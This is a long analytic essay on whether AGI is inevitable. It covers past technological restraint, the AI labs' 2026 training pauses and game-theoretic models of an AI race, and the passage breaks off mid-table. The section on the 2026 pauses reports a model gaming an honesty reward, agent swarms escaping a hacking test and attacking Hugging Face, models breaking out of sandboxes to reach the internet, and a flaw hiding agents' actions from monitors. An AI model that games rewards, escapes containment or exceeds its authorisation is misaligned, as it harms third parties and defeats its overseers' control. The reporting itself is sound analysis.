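Barnett and colleagues then say that the only real choice is whether to bring about full automation or wait while others do. This does not follow even if every earlier step is right, because people who cannot prevent something can often still affect when it happens and on what terms. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone more determinist than most, compares the end of the British Empire in different countries. The writer thinks Britain was bound to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became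 independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. The reply also extends the stream metaphor by pointing out that water runs downhill, yet some of it has been frozen on mountains for more than a million years.

The essay briefly gives a separate reason for haste, arguing that full automation would bring great wealth and medical cures. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Barnett's company expects investments, charity and government payments to support people instead. If it is right, low wages need not mean poverty, but those arrangements would take time to set up, and faster automation would leave less time to do it.

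The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable". A company that wants to automate all work has an obvious interest in persuading recruits that somebody will do it anyway, since that relieves them of responsibility for the result. This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make any step false. Drago also has a commercial interest, because Workshop Labs makes the kind of AI he recommends.

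He argues that people who truly thought the outcome was fixed would have no need to recruit, and compares those who do recruit to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. This doesn't follow, because someone who believes that a railway will certainly be built may still recruit workers in order to build it first and collect the fares.

But the recruiting does show that the date of AGI's arrival is not fixed. Drago notes that capable AI researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one more than a billion dollars. Hiring another researcher is worthwhile only if she changes when AGI arrives or who profits from it, and she could also delay its arrival by not taking the job.

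## Technologies that were held back, and some that were not

Barnett and colleagues describe bans that failed, but other bans have worked. The full record is the best test of the fourth condition for inevitability, that nobody stops the builders for good. Five cases cover most of its range: cloned and gene-edited babies, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, and a type of artificial bacterium that nobody knew how to make when scientists asked the world not to make it.

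People can hold a technology back to different degrees. They can delay it, so that it arrives later than it otherwise would have. They can limit it, so that few people have it or its owners use it less than they could. Or they can abstain permanently, never building it even though they could. A long enough delay would refute a prediction that AGI will arrive by a given date, and permanent abstention would also refute the claim that it will arrive "some day".

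The absence of a technology proves little if nobody wanted it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, therefore collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. The group has examined nuclear power in this way. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

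### Cloned and gene-edited babies

In 1996 scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, after 277 attempts. President Clinton soon barred federal funding for research on cloning people, and other governments took similar steps. Many observers thought these measures were futile. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 WIRED magazine predicted on its cover that somebody would clone a human being within twelve months. The media scholar David Karpf collects these forecasts in *The myth of technological inevitability* and points out that none came true.

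He attributes this to how laboratories work. A cloning team would need equipment, money and several willing members, all of whom would have to deceive their university's ethics board and risk never working in science again. That explanation is convincing for universities, but there was also little temptation to clone a person. Most people who want a child have an easier way to get one, and cloning is still wasteful and dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females and got two live babies.

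Karpf compares the cloning forecasts to Altman's promises about AGI. He also argues that private investors won't pay for basic research until most of the scientific uncertainty has gone. The comparison fails on this point, because investors are already putting far more money into AI research than any cloning laboratory ever received.

Gene editing offers parents more than cloning does, because it could remove an inherited disease from a family for good. In November 2018, six years after scientists described the editing tool CRISPR, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos. He went to prison for three years. Other researchers have apparently held back since then. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026), a CNN report, describes him as still the only researcher known to have engineered human embryos for implantation.

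Most of that restraint comes from law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that a 2020 survey of 106 countries found 75 that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that permitted it. In the United States, a budget clause that Congress has to renew every year forbids the Food and Drug Administration even to consider experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

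Several companies would like the law to change. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that journalists had linked to embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes her New York laboratory, which tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. She hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive has raised about $30 million, counts Altman among its backers and is exploring countries with different laws. Its founder says the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows that the method is safe.

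The money at stake for each family is small. A reporter told the California broadcaster KQED that Preventive's founder has suggested editing might one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per treatment cycle, whereas gene therapy after birth often costs millions. Most couples who carry a harmful mutation can instead have a clinic test their embryos and implant one that did not inherit it, but this doesn't always work. One couple who spoke to NPR got a single healthy embryo from several rounds of treatment, and then lost the pregnancy.

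An edited baby looks like any other, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from somebody involved, as they did when He Jiankui announced his. McCarthy reports that a girl died after a gene-editing trial at a Shanghai hospital in 2025. Her treatment was of a kind that does not affect later generations, but the case shows how easily a hospital can keep such things quiet. The hospital's ethics board blamed the treatment, yet neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public, and journalists revealed it the following year.

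Restraint over gene-edited babies depends heavily on the judgement that editing is not yet safe, and newer methods are already more accurate. If they become safe enough, opponents will have to rely on other objections, such as the fear that parents will use editing to make their children cleverer or taller. The yearly chance of another edited baby is therefore probably rising.

### Biological weapons

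The United States had an arsenal of biological weapons until President Nixon renounced them in 1969. His government thought them unreliable in battle, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists biological weapons among valuable technologies that people have held back, but adds that maybe these weapons "just aren't useful". Her doubt is reasonable, since a country gives up little by renouncing a weapon that might infect its own troops.

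The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, but at about the same time its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

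The Soviet Union, and then Russia, broke the treaty for about seventeen years. The treaty had no inspectors and still has none, because talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Inspectors would struggle anyway, since the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. In recent years the American government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny.

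AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical. The treaty may still have limited these weapons. As far as historians know, no army has used them on a large scale since Japan did in China in the 1930s and 1940s, though their poor military value may explain this as well as the treaty does.

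### Nuclear weapons

Governments wanted nuclear weapons much more. The United States spent about $2 billion developing the first ones, more than $30 billion in today's money, largely because it feared that Germany would build them first. Germany turned out to have made little progress.

In October 1949 a scientific committee under Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman overruled the committee within three months. American engineers tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable one by 1955. This is an unusually clear example of a government considering whether to forgo a technology and deciding against it for fear of a rival.

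Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states went better. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

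Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons to show what happens when a technology has no substitute. But Japan, West Germany and Sweden could all have built them and did not. America's promise to defend its allies gave them a kind of substitute. The United States also pressed friendly governments, such as South Korea's and Taiwan's, to end their programmes.

Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing a nuclear programme. The material for a bomb comes from large plants that enrich uranium, or from reactors that produce plutonium. Satellites can photograph both, inspectors can visit them, and earthquake sensors can pick up underground tests. But Iraq hid much of its programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and North Korea tested a bomb three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although its programme was widely known. Some governments are willing to use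 force to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

Controls on existing arsenals have weakened. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But inspections under New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range weapons, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. China never accepted such limits. It has at least 600 warheads and is adding more.

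### Nuclear power

Nuclear power also promised large gains. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that resisted it gave up $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, though its summary of the same research mentions tens of billions of dollars in some cases. Cleaner air would have saved most of those lives.

Local opponents stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany decided to shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and switched off the last three in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts calculates that safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build.

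Those rules also slowed the technology's development. Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with practice, and each doubling of the total ever built cuts the cost by a roughly constant fraction. If the fraction is 20%, three doublings cut the cost almost in half. Reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, companies built fewer reactors and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less and costs stayed high, which gave customers less reason to order reactors. In this way, restraint in one year can lower the chance that a technology is adopted in later years.

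Public opposition was only part of the reason nuclear power was held back. In the 1970s interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which would have hurt any expensive power station. Countries could also burn coal or gas instead. AI Impacts' most serious doubt about this example is that it is unclear who had a strong incentive to build reactors. A company that replaces a coal plant with a reactor cannot charge the people who benefit from cleaner air.

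A ban on nuclear power is easy to enforce within a country because nobody can hide a power station, but it doesn't apply in other countries. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and sells some to Italy, where the government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again. Worldwide, more than 400 reactors supply about 9% of all electricity, roughly half the share nuclear power had in the mid-1990s.

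### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. The immune system recognises germs by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

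In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make them and funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of the scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. They thought success was at least a decade away. Nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium from lifeless chemicals, so nobody knows what a mirror one would cost.

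Few people stood to lose much by not making mirror bacteria. The main commercial attraction is longer-lasting drugs made of mirror molecules, which the body's enzymes cannot break down, and chemists can make those molecules without mirror organisms. Colleagues might notice an attempt to make a mirror bacterium from published papers or orders for unusual chemicals. By late 2026 nobody had announced one, but the restraint was less than two years old, and nobody was yet able to make one.

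The history of geoengineering suggests that a small research community can quickly enforce such an agreement, but that one respected member can undo it. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Yet for decades most climate scientists would not work on it. After the editor of a major journal broke this taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

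### Comparing the five

| Technology | Who wanted it, and its cost | Substitute | How a breach comes to light | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned and gene-edited babies | Some parents and investors; editing might cost a few thousand dollars | Embryo testing, for most couples | Somebody involved talks | No known clone; one researcher made edited babies in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Some armies; cheap for a state | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Defectors and accidents | A ban since 1975, which Moscow broke for about 17 years |
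| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of governments; billions of dollars | A nuclear-armed ally, for some | Satellites, inspectors and test explosions | Nine countries have them |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments; billions of dollars a plant | Coal, gas and water power, later wind and sun | Anyone can see the plant | None in Italy or Germany; more than 400 reactors elsewhere |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories; cost unknown | Mirror molecules that chemists make | Papers and orders for chemicals | Nobody has made one, or could yet |

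A sceptic can fairly say that in none of these cases did everyone hold back from a technology that was strongly tempting and had only poor substitutes. Nuclear weapons come closest to fitting that description, and nine countries have them. Where nobody or almost nobody went ahead, the technology was dangerous to its users, not yet possible or of little use to most people. Grace and AI Impacts also looked for technologies that people had held back, so their lists can't be used to estimate how often restraint fails.

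There is also an opposite bias, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget those that stayed on paper. In the 1950s, for example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been more than 600,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that a technology nobody built would never have worked. Neither objection undermines Grace's more modest conclusion that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many suppose. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

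### What AGI has in common with them

The expected gains from AGI are larger than in any of the five cases, and a company can keep more of them. An AI company can charge for every hour of work its machine does, whereas nobody could charge for the clean air from a reactor. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If AGI also has no good substitute, as Barnett and colleagues argue, the temptation to develop it is more like the temptation to develop nuclear weapons than cloning.

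That temptation could weaken if people believed AGI would harm its owners. Grace points out that no economic force pushes people to build a machine they expect to ruin them. Armies gave up biological weapons more easily because they could not aim them, which supports her point. But executives and generals would have to believe in the danger before they built the machine, and many of them now believe the opposite.

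AGI is again like nuclear weapons in its hardware, at least for now. Outsiders can see the data centres, but can't easily tell what happens inside them. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine, just as a tank of bacteria may be for a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the records, as nuclear inspectors need access to enrichment plants.

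A finished AGI would be easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A country that steals the design of a bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, and this has kept the number of nuclear states low. Someone who stole an AGI would need only enough computers to run it. Bacteria are more like AGI, since a thief can grow a few stolen cells into as many as he wants.

Restraint on AI would also have to meet a stricter standard of success. Building half as many reactors roughly halves a country's risk, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a policy that did as well as nuclear non-proliferation, with nine owners instead of twenty, would still fail, because any one of the nine could endanger everyone. A single builder would also be enough to confirm the claim that AGI is inevitable.

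Norms among researchers helped to stop cloning and delayed geoengineering, but both fields were small and young. AI research employs many people who have built careers on it, and they are less likely to agree that it is shameful. Regulation might last longer than a norm. AI Impacts observes that officials get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse. During the covid pandemic, nobody tested a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers until several vaccines already had approval, though doing so earlier might have saved many thousands of lives. No AI regulator yet has the power that medical authorities have to refuse approval, and a government would have to create one before this caution could have any effect on AI.

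### Delay and permanent abstention

History offers much stronger evidence that people can delay or limit a technology than that they can abstain from it permanently. Opponents held back strep A vaccines and American nuclear reactors for decades, and governments kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons. No case can show that people will abstain from a technology forever, and the best candidates for permanent abstention are recent.

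Human cloning is the strongest example of a technology that was held back. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 29 years since Dolly was announced. But if the chance of somebody doing so were a steady 2% a year, the probability of 29 years without a clone would be about 56%, so the record so far would be unsurprising. The probability of a clone within 300 years would be 99.8%. Three decades is therefore too short a time to show whether people have given up a technology or will take it up in a century or two.

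The reasons for restraint are a better guide to how long it will last than how long it has lasted so far. Interest in cloning faded as researchers moved to gene editing, and with no community working on it, the chance each year that someone will do it may well keep shrinking. Restraint on gene editing rests largely on safety concerns, so it should weaken as the tools improve. Many people who want to hold AGI back also want to do so only until someone can make it safe. If they get what they want, AGI will still arrive, but later.

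Grace rightly complains that people who discuss AI often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. But some of the time gained might be lost if progress jumped when a ban ended. During a ban on training large models, for example, manufacturers would keep making better chips for other customers, and AI developers could start using them all at once afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for such jumps in the records of other technologies. It concentrates on pauses with outside causes, because a field that stalls when its own problems get harder is a poor guide to the effects of a ban.

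Nuclear power in America did not catch up in this way. Two reactors in Georgia, the first in decades that American builders had both begun and finished, went into service in 2023 and 2024. They cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, partly because few people still knew how to build reactors. A ban on AGI could have a similar effect if researchers dispersed and chip factories lost their orders, but much less of one if companies kept both busy with ordinary AI.

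## The pauses of 2026 as a test of whether developers can stop

The pauses of 2026 are more direct evidence of what AI developers would do if they had reason to stop than the history of earlier technologies is. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their own training more than once that year. Anthropic did so even though, early in the year, it had withdrawn a promise to pause.

### A promise withdrawn

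Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, it committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic dropped this commitment because it reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, so the promise was weaker than many people believed.

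The reasoning has some force, because when the most careful developer drops out, those who remain are on average less careful. But it applies much more to long pauses than to short ones, and Anthropic's engineers were already pausing briefly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two cases. In February the engineers discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April they froze all changes to their tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks but can reward cheating if a task is badly designed. The freeze lasted about a month, and they found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

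### The staff letter and the summer pauses

In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models. The attack did little damage. Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, because somebody had misconfigured an outside tester's system and left it connected to the internet.

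Two days before that report, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field. The programmer Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among 1,324 signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

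By then, OpenAI had begun to stop some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI first stopped its best models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the barriers around them. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

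The company said that these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring systems need about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some still had not resumed by the end of August.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however long that takes. But each company sets its own standard and decides when it has met it.

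### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

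He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. He did not propose a halt, but he thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time making them safe. He added that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak then to teach researchers much about the risks.

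*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements committed them to little, since nobody had agreed how much slower to go. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the hope of profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China all discouraged them.

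Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also had teams of AI agents test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on, and used them to break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

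On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already trained the model, so shelving it is weaker evidence about whether a developer can stop building new ones.

### Anthropic's winter delay

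No incident prompted the longest delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next leading model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also barred each new leading model, for its first 14 days, from helping to develop its successors, except in safety research.

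| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks in summer | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To test its safeguards on smaller runs first |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in summer | Claude's break-ins during tests |
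| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days from 20 September | A model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next leading model | At least six weeks from November | Better security and alignment |

These episodes refute the crudest version of the race argument, that competition leaves a developer unable to stop. Anthropic announced its winter delay 11 days after going public, when it had new investors to please. Nine months before the delay, it had dropped its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone might do harm. That decision is consistent with the delay if six weeks is too short for the company to lose its place among the leading developers.

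But the pauses were short and mostly resembled repairs. A company that stopped all its work for four weeks every year would take about five years and five months to do five years of work. OpenAI and Anthropic lost less time than that because their other work continued. Astra itself came out on 3 September, and Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November.

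Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal systems, they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes. A competitor deciding whether to pause would have even less evidence than these groups had.

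### What governments did

The American government showed in mid-2026 that it could interrupt a company's plans. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. These interventions affected who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

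President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29, he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promise to supervise themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about advanced AI. The channel may keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what AI systems either country can train.

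By early December Congress had passed no law in response to Amodei's essay. On 30 November, the day he announced Anthropic's delay, he published a sequel asking for legislation, and Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, also quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones cannot. Sacks may be right about the companies' motive or the plan's effect, but they were still asking for a limit that they said they could not impose on one another.

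In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his refusal depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is as well as on what his rivals do. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing pushes others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also gives the company more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

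### The race as a game

People often describe the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does. In the original story, two prisoners would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Whether AI developers are in the same position depends on how much they fear a disaster.

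Suppose two developers each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, each gains 4 units of value. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival gains nothing. If both race, each has an equal chance of gaining the 10, so its expected gain is 5. Racing may also cause a disaster in which each developer loses an amount L, even if only one raced. The probability of disaster is 0.20 if both race, 0.15 if one does and zero if neither does.

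If only one developer races, it can therefore expect 10 − 0.15L, while the developer that paused can expect −0.15L. If both race, each can expect 5 − 0.20L. One developer's results are as follows.

| Cost of a disaster (L) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.5 | −7.5 | −5 |
| 200 | 4 | −20 | −30 | −35 |

When L is 10, the developers face a true prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (8.5 against 4) or races (3 against −1.5). Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both paused.

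When L is 50, a developer does better to pause if its rival pauses, gaining 4 rather than 2.5, and to race if its rival races, losing 5 rather than 7.5. Both pausing and both racing are now stable outcomes, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer should pause if it is more than 62.5% confident that its rival will.

When L is 200, a developer does better to pause whatever its rival does. Even if the rival races, joining in would raise the chance of disaster from 0.15 to 0.20, and the extra expected loss of 10 exceeds the expected gain of 5. Whatever the rival does, racing is best if L is below 40, and pausing is best if L is above 100.

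Borretti argues, roughly, that L is large. He answers the objection that China will build superintelligence if America does not by saying that if Americans can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. But each side acts on its own estimate of the danger. If a developer agrees that a disaster would mean a loss of 50 but thinks it only a fifth as likely, its results are those in the row for 10, and it will race. A frightened developer may therefore pause while a confident one carries on. Only better evidence about the danger could settle that disagreement, so inspectors could not resolve it.

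Inspection matters most in the middle case, where each developer would pause if it were sure the other would too. It can also help when L is 10, if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. A developer that secretly races gains an extra 4.5 in every round before its rival notices. Once the rival starts racing too, each loses 1 per round compared with a joint pause. If the rival notices after one round, the cheater comes out ahead only if fewer than five rounds remain at that point. If noticing takes three rounds, the cheater comes out ahead with up to thirteen rounds remaining. A developer that expected to build AGI before anyone noticed would have little reason to worry about later rounds.

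A government can change the payoffs more directly by fining developers that race. With L at 10, a fine of 5 would cut the lone racer's result from 8.5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get by pausing. Pausing would also become the better choice when the rival raced. The fine would therefore remove the dilemma, provided the government could detect racing and collect the money.

The model also leaves out everyone except the developers. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that killed millions of people might count as 10 to its shareholders and 200 to a government responsible for those people. The model doesn't include partial slowdowns like those of 2026, or the possibility that one developer is far enough ahead to stop for a month without losing its lead. It also treats the chance of disaster as fixed, whereas Amodei wants a slower pace because safety research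 might reduce that chance.

### How few could race

A joint pause works only if every developer keeps it, so it is less likely to last when more developers are involved. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in any given year, independently of the others. Two developers would have about a 36% chance of both keeping it for ten years. Five would have about an 8% chance, and twenty would have almost none. The chances would be better if a law bound all of them.

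Borretti finds it encouraging that so few countries are competing to build the most advanced AI. He notes that even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, whereas only America and China, the two largest economies, are in this race. He dismisses Europe as irrelevant, but the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that Taiwan's TSMC uses to make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. A few governments could therefore prevent a large new project, which strengthens his case.

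The top developers' lead is much smaller than this concentration suggests. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

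Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. If only the leading closed developers paused for two years, the others would have six times as long as they needed to catch up. A long pause would have to include Chinese companies and everyone who trains large open-weight models.

However, a lag of four months does not prove that the followers could keep up the same pace alone. It shows how quickly they can match what the leaders have already built, and nobody has built AGI yet. The followers know which methods have worked for the leaders, and some train their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have nothing new to copy and would have to pay for more of the research themselves.

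### From weeks to decades

OpenAI could end each of its pauses by fixing its own systems. Its researchers kept their jobs, and its investors could expect the lost weeks to make little difference. A pause lasting decades would have none of these advantages. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would need another use for them, and nobody knows what discovery would make it safe to resume. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that developers can stop for weeks when they are frightened enough, but they provide hardly any evidence that all developers could stop for decades, as they would have to for the fourth condition for inevitability to fail.

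Such a pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $125 million in two years and about $30,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper. The trend would probably slow during a pause, since developers discover many of the savings by training large models. Even at half the speed, the run would cost about $5.5 million after ten years, which thousands of companies could afford.

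## What the claim implies for governance and safety planning

A minister who thinks a decades-long pause is bound to collapse will fund different things from one who thinks it might hold. People who want to influence AGI have proposed four broad plans: to build it carefully before others do, prepare for its arrival, slow it down or develop other technologies first, or prohibit it. Each plan assumes something different about how much people can still change the outcome.

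| Plan | What it assumes about AGI's arrival | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Build it first, carefully | Somebody else will build it soon, whatever we do | Joining the race makes everyone hurry |
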